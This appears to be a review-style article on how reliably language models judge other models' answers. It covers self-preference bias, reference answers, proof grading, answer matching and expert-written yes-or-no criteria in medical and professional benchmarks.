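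Judges were also more likely to pass wrong answers that they had written themselves, a bias known as self-preference. The difference was largest when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as one, and a human reference reduced it. Some of the difference may not be favouritism, because a judge marking its own wrong answer has by definition got the question wrong, but it may be able to answer the question correctly when the wrong answer is another model's. It would therefore miss more errors in its own answers even without any preference for them. A fairer test would use only questions that the judge had got wrong, and compare how often it passed its own wrong answers with how often it passed those of other models.

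The bias also extends to other models that resemble the judge. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared the solutions of 12 models and found that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own, both within and across model families. Similar models may well make the same mistakes, so a judge from a different family is the safer choice.

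### Evidence from newer judges

The judges in VERDICTS date from 2024, but newer ones have been tested on JudgeBench, which also gives the judge no answer key. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from existing datasets, pairing a correct answer to each problem with an incorrect one. According to Zhou and colleagues, Tan's team found that models that solved more of the problems also judged them better. The much higher kappas of newer judges on JudgeBench may therefore come largely from their ability to solve the problems.

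We can't infer from that how well a 2026 judge marks questions it still can't answer. A single kappa for each model combines the problems the model can solve with those it can't. To repeat the VERDICTS analysis with current models, researchers would need harder questions, because the best judges may now get too few of the old ones wrong. The most informative results on newer models come from research on factual knowledge.

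### Recognising a fact

People can often recognise a name that they couldn't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied whether language models can do the same. They distinguish recognising a fact one couldn't recall from checking a computation one couldn't produce, and from appreciating writing one couldn't have written.

Researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight small models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could state the answer themselves. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the answers collapsed, while the ability to judge them faded more slowly.

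Davidson and colleagues also tested large 2026 models on real facts, such as the final scores of basketball games. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked a yes-or-no question about whether a given score was correct, it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

These figures include games whose scores GPT 5.4 could recall, so they overstate how well it judges the others. If it could recall half of the scores and judged those games perfectly, it would still have to accept 60% of right scores and reject 76% of wrong ones in the other half to reach the overall figures. That averages 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. On this rough calculation, GPT 5.4 can judge some facts that it can't recall, although the near-zero kappas in VERDICTS might suggest otherwise.

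But this ability is too weak to replace an answer key. If a game had 1,000 plausible final scores, a judge that accepts 12% of wrong answers would accept about 120 of them. The error rate also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. Davidson and colleagues note that a model can reject "The capital of France is Banana" much more easily than "The capital of France is London". Wrong answers from another language model are usually plausible, like the London example.

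Outdated answers are a particular risk. When the researchers trained models on a new version of an invented fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Similarly, on real facts about the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American music chart, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position in a neighbouring week than if it was a random song from the top ten. A judge might also accept an answer based on a repealed law or an old accounting standard, even if its own answer would use the current one.

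Within the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families, the smaller models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones, which would make them lenient judges. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest, refused to answer most questions on the less widely covered subjects, but it didn't refuse to judge proposed answers to them. A developer who relies on refusals to reveal gaps in a model's knowledge may therefore get confident verdicts on questions the model would have refused to answer. More reasoning didn't meaningfully improve accuracy, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

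### Checking a computation

Checking can be much easier than answering when the work itself contains what the judge needs. A judge can check a completed Sudoku grid without having the solution, by confirming that no digit repeats in any row, column or box, while solving the puzzle may take a long search. Whether such searches can always be avoided is still an open question, known as P versus NP.

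Lu and colleagues looked for this difference in 37 models and nine sets of problems. The judge saw a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about it and ruled it correct or incorrect. The researchers measured how much a judge would help if a model kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. They call this verifier gain, and define it as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

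A judge that accepts everything has a gain of zero, however accurate the model is. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct answers and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Then 63 of the 73 accepted answers are correct, or 86%, and the gain over the model's overall accuracy of 70% is 16 percentage points.

Judges gave larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of school-level maths problems than on general knowledge, social science and natural science. Lu and colleagues explain that checking the answer to a knowledge question takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. Several of the knowledge tests are also multiple choice, so a judge saves little searching for possible answers.

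The basketball results, where GPT 5.4 judged scores better than it recalled them, may differ from these because the studies used different kinds of wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues altered the true answers, while Lu and colleagues used mistakes that models had made. A judge may find those mistakes convincing for the same reasons as the model that made them. Lu and colleagues' test is closer to what an LLM judge normally faces, but it used older open-weight models, so newer ones might do better.

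Models gained least from judging their own answers. This may be partly because some models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check adds little. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% by the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models.

Most professional questions combine knowledge and computation. In the lease example, a judge can check that $10,500 × 9/12 is $7,875 without knowing any accounting, but it needs accounting knowledge to check that the expense should be spread over the lease. A long, correct calculation may make a wrong accounting treatment look more convincing.

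A judge can sometimes find evidence of an answer's quality in the work itself. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of attempts by AI agents at computer tasks, one successful and one failed. It scored the successful attempt higher in roughly 73–78% of pairs, depending on the scoring method. In one task, the agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. The successful agent ran the slow original query for five minutes and compared its output with the new query's, while the other agent never checked its query against the original database. A judge could see that difference without writing the query itself.

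### Hard problems and strong authors

Zhou and colleagues separately examined how a judge's accuracy depends on the difficulty of the problem, the ability of the model that wrote the answer, and the ability of the judge. They had 15 models both write and judge answers to 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Every problem had a known answer, but the judges didn't see it. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers measured difficulty by the average success rate.

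On harder problems, judges rejected more correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. This is what we would expect if judges compare each answer with their own. The judge's own answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem. When it is wrong, a correct answer won't match it, but neither will most wrong answers. In 39.1% of the cases where judges rejected a correct answer on a hard problem, the judge's own solution was found to contain a mistake. That leaves most of the rejections unexplained, and another language model did the counting, so comparison with a wrong solution is probably only part of the cause.

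The ability of the model that wrote the answer mainly affected how many wrong answers the judge accepted. When Qwen 2.5 72B judged maths solutions, it caught 68% of the wrong ones by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3 32B. Both models solved the same problems, so differences in difficulty can't explain the drop. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, while a strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer.

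The value of a judge's pass depends heavily on how many wrong answers the judge catches. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge passes 95% of those. If it catches 68% of the wrong answers, about 87% of the answers it passes are correct. If it catches only 17%, the figure falls to 73%. A pass then gives the developer almost no information, since 70% of the answers were correct to begin with.

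Judges that are better at solving problems don't always mark answers more accurately. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose steadily with the judge's problem-solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard maths problems, which the models writing the answers solved 10–30% of the time on average, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. On hard reasoning problems, judges did worse than guessing. These limits apply to the models tested, the strongest of which were GPT-4o and open-weight models of similar age. A newer judge would find many of the same problems easy, but the answers it has to mark now also come from stronger models.

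### Grading mathematical proofs

Knowing the final answer isn't enough to judge a mathematical proof. One false claim can invalidate the proof even if every later step is logically valid, and *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that such an error can be completely invisible on the surface. The judge has to check every step, including whether each cited theorem exists and applies.

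In early 2025, leading models could rarely write correct olympiad proofs. For *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), seven people with olympiad medals or relevant doctoral training marked five models' solutions to problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top school-level contest. DeepSeek R1 did best, with 3.8% of its solutions fully correct. Where a problem had a definite final answer, R1 found it 63.2% of the time, but none of the solutions with correct final answers was a correct proof.

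The models then judged a mixture of correct solutions and wrong ones written by models. R1 accepted 48% of the correct solutions and 43% of the wrong ones, while OpenAI's o1 accepted 31% of the correct solutions and 39% of the wrong ones. When the judges saw one of each and had to pick the correct one, they succeeded 46–57% of the time, which is close to chance. The correct solutions came from an online maths forum, so a judge that favoured the way language models write would also have done badly.

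LLMs have since become better at grading proofs, but experts still do it better. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started with correct solutions and inserted subtle errors that should lower the score by a certain number of points out of 7. In one version of the test, the judge received only the problem and the solution to grade. In the other, it also received a correct solution and a marking scheme.

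The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements by the square of their size. On a scale from 0 to 7, a seven-point disagreement counts 49 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76, and no model agreed with the expert grades as closely. The test is small, and its errors were deliberately hard to spot, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to catch. But the problems and their solutions had been public for over a year, so some models may have seen them in training.

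The experts gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90% for competitions that mark solutions only right or wrong, but raw agreement tends to be higher when there are fewer possible grades.

Changing how a model arrives at a grade can improve accuracy. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a justification for every grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rate how fair these were, with more of the attempts going to the most promising grades. This raised quadratic weighted kappa by 26.4% over ProofGrader, an earlier grading method, and reduced grading error by 14%. The models could evidently recognise some errors that they missed when asked for a grade outright.

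Research-level proofs are harder to use as a test because few have reliable expert verdicts. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 16 such proofs, each refereed by two or three mathematicians. Thirteen of the proofs were flawed, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 81% of the time. The benchmark therefore checks whether the judge finds the same errors as the referees, not just whether it reaches the same verdict.

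More thorough checking catches more errors but can make a judge too strict. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), ordinary LLM judges missed the flaws in invalid proofs and reported non-existent gaps in valid ones. An agent that checked each step separately found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones. It rejected the other three, which relied on unstated conventions. One inverted the diagonal entries of a matrix, which is impossible if any entry is zero. The agent rejected this proof because the problem's definition allowed zeros, but a human expert assumed there were none, as is usual in that field.

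Software that checks proofs mechanically can also reject valid work. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates ordinary written proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The system passed few of the 81 incorrect or incomplete proofs in its test, but it also rejected 15 of the 56 correct ones (about 27%), marking 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. A proof that Lean accepts is correct as written in Lean, but a rejection may mean only that the translation failed or left something out.

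Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing questions for which no correct proof exists. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test in which models are asked to prove false statements, made by altering true ones from recent research papers. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge doesn't have to check the mathematics. It only classifies whether the model claimed a proof, changed the statement, admitted that it couldn't prove it, or pointed out that it was false. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 95% of 100 sampled responses.

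## Comparing an output with a supplied answer

A judge given a correct reference answer only has to decide whether the response gives the same answer, not whether it is right. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this answer matching in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. The expertise comes from whoever wrote the reference, as with the $4,875 question about the lease. This is probably why human references raised the judges' kappa so much on questions the judges had got wrong.

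### The steps of a comparison

The judge first has to find the response's final answer. In an example from *AutoVerifier* (2026), the reference answer to a yes-or-no question is "Yes", and the response ends in "No" after a long explanation. The judge has to go by the "No", even if parts of the explanation seem to agree with the reference. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges that compare answers with references, counts a response as wrong if it derives the right result but then states a different one. The judging prompt in *SCI-Verifier* (2025) has a separate category for responses with no usable final answer, such as those that break off, refuse, or give an answer and then retract it.

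The judge then has to put both answers into the same form. Suppose a question asks for a torque in newton metres, the reference is 6.79 Nm and the response is just 6.79. The rule in *AutoVerifier* accepts the bare number only if the question fixes the unit and the response has a single final number. Otherwise the judge gives no verdict. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) uses a looser rule that treats 16 and 16 km as equal. The looser rule is harmless when the question asks for kilometres, but if the question doesn't name a unit, a response that meant 16 miles could also pass.

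Next, the judge compares the two. *CoSineVerifier* counts 2.909 and 32/11 as equal because they agree to two decimal places. For algebraic expressions, both prompts tell the judge to work through the equivalence step by step and, if still unsure, to substitute numbers. For example, (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 both equal 9 when x is 2 and 16 when x is 3. Matching at a few points is good evidence of equivalence, but not proof. If the answer has several parts, all must match, though their order doesn't matter unless the question specifies one.

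The prompt has to specify whether faulty reasoning can affect the judge's verdict. *SCI-Verifier* and *CoSineVerifier* tell the judge to ignore errors in the reasoning and compare only the final answers. The annotators for BFF-Bench were told to take such errors into account. Checking the reasoning catches answers that are right by luck, but it requires much of the expertise that the reference was meant to replace.

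### Knowledge that the judge still needs

A judge comparing two answers has to recognise when they mean the same thing. *VerifyBench* treats "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer, and accepts both systematic and common names of chemicals. A judge that can't identify propan-2-one as acetone would mark a correct response wrong. In the lease example, the judge has to recognise that "a liability of $4,875 for lease costs not yet paid" describes an accrued expense.

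*CompassVerifier* (2025) warns that judges with a weak grasp of mathematical equivalence may reject correct answers written in a different notation. To address this, the researchers had a language model rewrite each reference formula in one to three equivalent ways, checked the new versions with algebra software and added them to the judge's training data.

The knowledge needed to compare two answers is usually much easier to acquire than the knowledge needed to answer the question. A student may know two names for a compound without being able to work out which compound a reaction produces. But this difference shrinks as answers become more complex. Chandak and colleagues note that deciding whether two proofs are equivalent can require great expertise.

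### Answer matching as a replacement for multiple choice

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because a computer can mark them without interpreting the answers. Chandak and colleagues showed that models can often find the right option without seeing the question. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the answer options alone. It picked the correct option 83% of the time on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options.

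They propose removing the options from multiple-choice questions and having the model answer in its own words. A second model, given the question and the correct option, then decides whether the response matches that option. To test this, they compared several marking methods on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which corrects for chance in nearly the same way as Cohen's kappa.

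| Marking method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, no reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, matching against the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3, matching against the reference | 0.98 |

DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the small Qwen model. When both had a reference answer, the small model did almost as well as DeepSeek V3, and far better than DeepSeek V3 did without one. However, the answers in MATH are numbers and formulas, which are unusually easy to compare.

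The researchers therefore also tested questions with answers in ordinary language, taken from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two of them independently marked about 800 responses on each set. With the reference answer, small Qwen3 models agreed with the human marks nearly as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models fell within the range of human disagreement. Models judging without a reference answer did worse. Over 80% of the errors made by the two strongest of these, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, were wrong answers marked correct.

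The human markers weren't experts in all these subjects, so they also relied on the reference answers. Their marks can show that a model compares answers as well as a person does, but can't reveal mistakes in the references. The researchers also didn't test whether the matcher would wrongly accept vague answers or several answers given at once.

Small models have only recently become good enough to judge whether an output matches a supplied answer. Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, did this poorly. Grading with a newer model needn't cost more than multiple-choice testing, because models write longer responses when they have options to consider, and the matching adds little to the cost.

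### Equally accurate judges with different errors

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), a University of Stuttgart study, tested how much a judge's design affects its verdicts when it has a reference answer. The study used 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many academic fields. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the questions, and ten other models judged the answers as correct or incorrect with the official answer in the prompt. Each judge used every combination of three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort, for 60 designs in all.

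Average accuracy was 96.5%, and no design scored below 92.7%. Accuracy was almost the same at default reasoning effort (96.5%) as at low effort (96.4%). We would expect this if the judges were mostly comparing answers rather than solving the problems.

But judges with similar accuracy made very different kinds of errors. The counts below are calculated from the paper's figures for each judge's total errors and the share of those errors that were wrong answers marked correct. Each judge gave about 3,600 verdicts.

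| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 96.7% | 105 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 57 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 105 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3% | 78 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 65 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 208 | 6 |

GLM-5.3 would make the model it judged look better than it was, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's errors would nearly cancel out in the overall score. Almost all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were lenient, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest it may have favoured answers from another Google model.

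More detailed prompts made the judges stricter but no more accurate. Between the shortest and the longest prompt, the number of wrong answers passed fell from about 330 to 249, while the number of correct answers failed rose from about 76 to 226. This is probably partly because the longest prompt also required judges to check the reasoning and to fail a response for a single critical error, even if the final answer looked right. The judge may therefore have been following its instructions when it made some of these "errors".

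The accuracy figures are less reliable than they look, because most of the true labels came from the judges themselves. If at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed on an answer, the researchers took the majority verdict as correct. This rule settled 553 of the 600 answers, including 429 on which the judges were unanimous and so could not be marked wrong. If nearly all the judges made the same mistake, it would be scored as correct.

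The researchers labelled the other 47 answers by hand, and the judges' average accuracy on these was 64.4%. Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors imply that at least 31 of the 47 answers were wrong, so a judge that marked all 47 wrong would have scored at least 66%, slightly better than the average judge. Low accuracy is expected here because these were the most disputed cases, but they are the only ones whose labels didn't depend on the judges' agreement.

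The study also didn't test the judges without the official answer, so it can't show how much of their accuracy came from having that answer, or how they did on questions they couldn't have answered themselves.

### People without legal expertise

A reference can also help people judge answers outside their field. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collects 876 questions that members of the public sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the official replies. One person asked how to measure the floor area of a storey with an open-air corridor. The area helps determine whether the storey legally counts as "windowless" and needs extra fire equipment. The fire-safety decree takes its definition of floor area from a separate building decree, which measures to the centrelines of the walls. Someone without legal training might never find that definition, but could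 easily check whether a response agreed with an official reply that cited it.

Two of the researchers, who had no specialised legal expertise, independently marked GPT-4o's answers using the official replies and the relevant legal documents. Their kappa was 0.88, so they applied the references consistently, but a fire-safety lawyer might not have agreed with them. They had also helped build the dataset, so they probably knew the regulations better than most outsiders.

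GPT-4o then judged the same answers against the official replies, and agreed with the human marks in 88.3% of cases:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

These figures give a kappa of about 0.74. The judge passed only 3% of the wrong answers but failed 15% of the correct ones, even though it was marking its own work, which might have made it lenient. It tended to fail answers that were more detailed than a short supplied answer, or that were correct but less specific. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for answers that were factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer". The second requirement has no clear threshold, so the judge was partly grading quality, although it could only answer 1 or 0.

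### When the reference is wrong

Judges don't always follow a wrong reference. *Judging Against the Reference* tested when they do by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, for instance, Gianluigi Buffon became either another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or an unrelated person. The judge then marked one answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. A verdict counted as accurate if it followed whichever reference the judge had received.

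On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the original reference answers to 49.8% with unrelated replacements. With plausible replacements, it fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. The judges' most common error was marking answers that matched the wrong reference as incorrect. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced the drop for unrelated replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points.

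Newer reasoning models did much better, with GPT-5 losing at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. The paper concludes that greater capability doesn't solve the problem, but its evidence comes from comparing larger and smaller models in the same families. The ordinary version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 49.3 points on the science questions, while the reasoning version lost 13.8.

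The judges departed from wrong references most when their own knowledge of the subject was probably strong. The drop was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, and larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one.

In one comparison, the researchers took questions that a judge had answered incorrectly and replaced the correct reference with the judge's own wrong answer. The judge's accuracy was almost the same as with the correct reference. So when the judge didn't know the answer, its mistaken belief did little to stop it from following a correct reference.

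LLM judges' tendency to follow references also makes unchecked references risky. A judge that is competent in the subject may detect a mistake, but one that isn't will probably repeat it in its verdicts. Someone who knows the field therefore has to check the references, including those written by strong models, such as the GPT-4 answer key that Krumdick and colleagues had to correct.

### When the reference is incomplete

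A correct reference can also leave out other valid answers or go out of date. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured the effect on short factual questions, each with a list of acceptable answers. Their annotators saw only the question and the response, and looked up the facts themselves. This matters because human markers who rely on the same references as the judge can't show what those references leave out.

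The researchers sampled 998 answers from an existing dataset and labelled 400 of them. They estimated that about 30% of the answers the dataset marked incorrect were correct, and about 4% of those it marked correct were wrong. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

LLM judges that saw only the references made the same kind of error. The error rates below are each judge's average score for wrong answers, and 1 minus its average score for correct answers. For a binary judge, these are roughly the shares of wrong answers it passed and correct answers it failed.

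| Method | Error on wrong answers | Error on correct answers | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Binary judge | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| Five-point judge | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

The binary judge marked about a fifth of the correct answers as wrong. Its average error was almost the same as the five-point judge's, which again suggests that the answer format matters little by itself.

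FactForm, the researchers' proposed solution, searches Wikipedia using only the question, so that the response can't influence the results. A model summarises these in a short note. A judge then fills in a multiple-choice form, and a program converts its choices into a score. If the response matches a reference, it gets full marks without the judge consulting the note. Otherwise, the score is based on the note. If the note is inconclusive, the program usually relies on the judge's own knowledge, and gives 0.5 if the judge is unsure. The program also cuts the score sharply if the response contains a false statement about what the question asked.

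By looking up facts, FactForm more than halved the error on correct answers, but it passed more wrong answers than the binary judge and cost about four times as much. The binary judge also had a lower average error on answers that the dataset had already marked correct (0.192 against 0.244). When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the simpler methods. Looking up facts is therefore most useful when the references are likely to have gaps. It also requires a good source, and Wikipedia may be a poor one for specialised questions about tax or medicine.

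### When several answers are acceptable

The simplest way to handle several correct answers is to list them all and pass a response that matches any one. This works when there are only a few, such as the different names of a city. Otherwise, benchmark designers can use only questions with one answer. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that both markers considered specific enough and that had a single correct answer. This left 493 of about 800 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 of 198 from GPQA Diamond. It removed many of the law, psychology and history questions, so the near-human agreement that Chandak and colleagues report comes mostly from scientific and technical subjects.

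The lease question is harder to fix in either way. An accountant could add the ordinary lease treatment as a second reference, but its figures depend on the interest rate used to discount the payments, which the question doesn't give. No list of figures could cover every valid answer, so the second reference would have to describe a method, and the judge would need to know enough accounting to tell whether a response had applied it correctly.

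For some tasks, comparing a response with a reference is harder than checking it directly. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for a graph (a network of points and links) that contains a cycle. A judge can check a response by finding a cycle in it. Deciding whether it has the same structure as a reference graph can be much harder, and a graph with a different structure may be just as correct. Here it is better to give the judge the requirement than an example that meets it. The same applies to summaries, translations and computer programs, which can be good in too many ways to list.

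## Yes-or-no criteria written by experts

Many professional tasks have no single right answer, but an expert can still list what a good answer must contain. Two doctors might word their advice on a swollen knee differently and still agree that the patient should go to hospital. If a doctor turns that requirement into a yes-or-no criterion, the judge only has to decide whether the response meets it, not what good advice is, though some criteria leave much more for the judge to work out than others.

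### From criteria to a score

Suppose an adult asks online about a hot, swollen knee and a fever, which could mean an infected joint. A doctor writes four criteria for the answer and gives each a weight. The judge then marks a response:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Advises emergency care within 24 hours | +10 | Met |
| Names paracetamol for the pain | +3 | Met |
| Gives an appropriate dose | +5 | Not met |
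| Recommends taking leftover antibiotics | −6 | Met |

The last criterion describes an error, so "met" means that the response makes it. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, a set of 2,756 medical cases from online forums, use this formula:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights.

The response gets (10 + 3 − 6) / 18, or 0.39. If the errors outweigh everything else, the score is 0.

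Other benchmarks turn the marks into scores differently. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives no points to a response with a safety-critical error, so the advice on leftover antibiotics might reduce the same response to 0. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 criteria per case and weights them equally. Choosing the weights therefore requires expertise too, and a judge can mark every criterion correctly and still produce a misleading score.

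Benchmark designers give the experts fairly similar rules for writing criteria. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks in law and finance. Each criterion had to cover one thing, contain all the information needed to mark it, and be objective enough that most readers would agree on the mark. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rule on information. "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is a good criterion, while "Mentions the capital of Canada" is a bad one because the judge has to know the capital.

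Writing such criteria is slow. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 15 to 60 criteria per task. Each task took a specialist 10 to 20 hours, including marking three responses, and reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria. The method still needs an expert, but only once per task, after which the judge can mark any number of responses.

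### How much knowledge a criterion leaves to the judge

The criteria for the swollen knee differ in how much medicine the judge needs to know:

| Criterion | What the judge has to do | Medical knowledge the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Names paracetamol | Find the drug in the response | That acetaminophen is the same drug |
| Advises emergency care within 24 hours | Decide whether the wording amounts to this advice | Almost none |
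| Gives an appropriate dose | Find the dose and decide whether it suits this patient | The usual dose and the reasons to change it |
| Gives a single dose of 500 mg to 1 g | Find the dose and compare two numbers | Almost none |

Applying the criterion about emergency care takes little medical knowledge but some interpretation. "Go to A&E tonight" clearly meets it and "have it looked at soon" clearly doesn't. "Go to hospital if it gets worse" is harder to judge, because it mentions hospital but lets the patient wait. The doctor could settle such cases by adding to the criterion that the advice must be unconditional.

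The criterion "Gives an appropriate dose" looks just as narrow and still takes a yes-or-no answer, but the judge has to know which dose is appropriate. A judge that doesn't is in the same position as one marking an accounting answer without a key. In the last row, the doctor solves this by writing the dose range into the criterion.

But a valid answer can fail the rewritten criterion. The usual adult dose of extended-release paracetamol, which is sold in the US, is 1,300 mg every eight hours. A response recommending that dose would fail, although the daily total is within the normal limit. A judge with some competence in pharmacology might have passed it under the vaguer wording. The doctor could add the extended-release dose as an alternative, but can't foresee every valid answer.

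Another solution is to let the judge report that a criterion doesn't fit. Nagl recommends keeping "not met" separate from "not applicable" and "uncertain", even for binary criteria. The judge could then pass the 1,300 mg answer to a person. This only works if the judge can detect that the answer might be valid, which again requires some knowledge. It would be simpler to send every dose outside the range to a person.

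### HealthBench and its test against physicians

Many tests of this method follow HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025. HealthBench uses weighted criteria to score responses in health conversations. The researchers tested the automated grader, GPT-4.1, by having it and physicians mark whether responses met the same criteria, then comparing the marks using macro-F1.

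GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' judgements. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation, so the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would have scored 0.44.

This is a fairly low standard, because the physicians often disagreed with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the physicians' 60,896 judgements of 29,511 combinations of a conversation, a response and a criterion. Most combinations had two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of them.

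The choice of criterion explained only 4–7% of the variation in disagreement between physicians. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user had left out context or phrased the question ambiguously, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% where there was none. But unclear questions explained only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

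HealthBench's test provides little evidence about criteria like "names paracetamol". It used only 34 criteria for more than 3,600 prompts, so the criteria had to be general and couldn't include the facts of each case. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the criteria as normative, factual or procedural, the models labelled about 70% as normative. The models agreed only moderately on these labels, but criteria of this kind probably require a good deal of judgement from the grader.

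### Later tests against experts

ClinConsensus has the largest test among the later benchmarks. Two separate groups of physicians marked the responses of 11 models to 250 cases, with 30 criteria per case, or 82,500 decisions per group. Agreement between the two groups averaged a macro-F1 of 0.772. GPT-5.1 scored 0.759 against the physicians' decisions, and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.777.

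After training on physicians' marks, the Qwen model reached 0.826, agreeing with the physicians better than the two groups agreed with each other. It had probably learned how the physicians mark rather than more medicine. The researchers tested it on responses from models it hadn't seen in training, but the physicians had marked all the models on the same 250 cases, so Qwen had probably already seen the same criteria.

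LiveMedBench has a much smaller test, with 50 cases and two physicians. A small language model wrote the criteria from advice that physicians had given online, and the two physicians approved 96% and 91% of them. When GPT-4.1 marked responses against the criteria, it agreed with the physicians at a macro-F1 of 0.76, while the physicians agreed with each other at 0.89. GPT-4.1's scores for each case correlated with the physicians' at 0.54, against 0.26 for a judge that graded each response as a whole. With 50 cases, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.31 to 0.71 and −0.02 to 0.50, so the advantage is likely but not certain. The comparison may also favour the criteria, because the physicians used them to mark the responses too.

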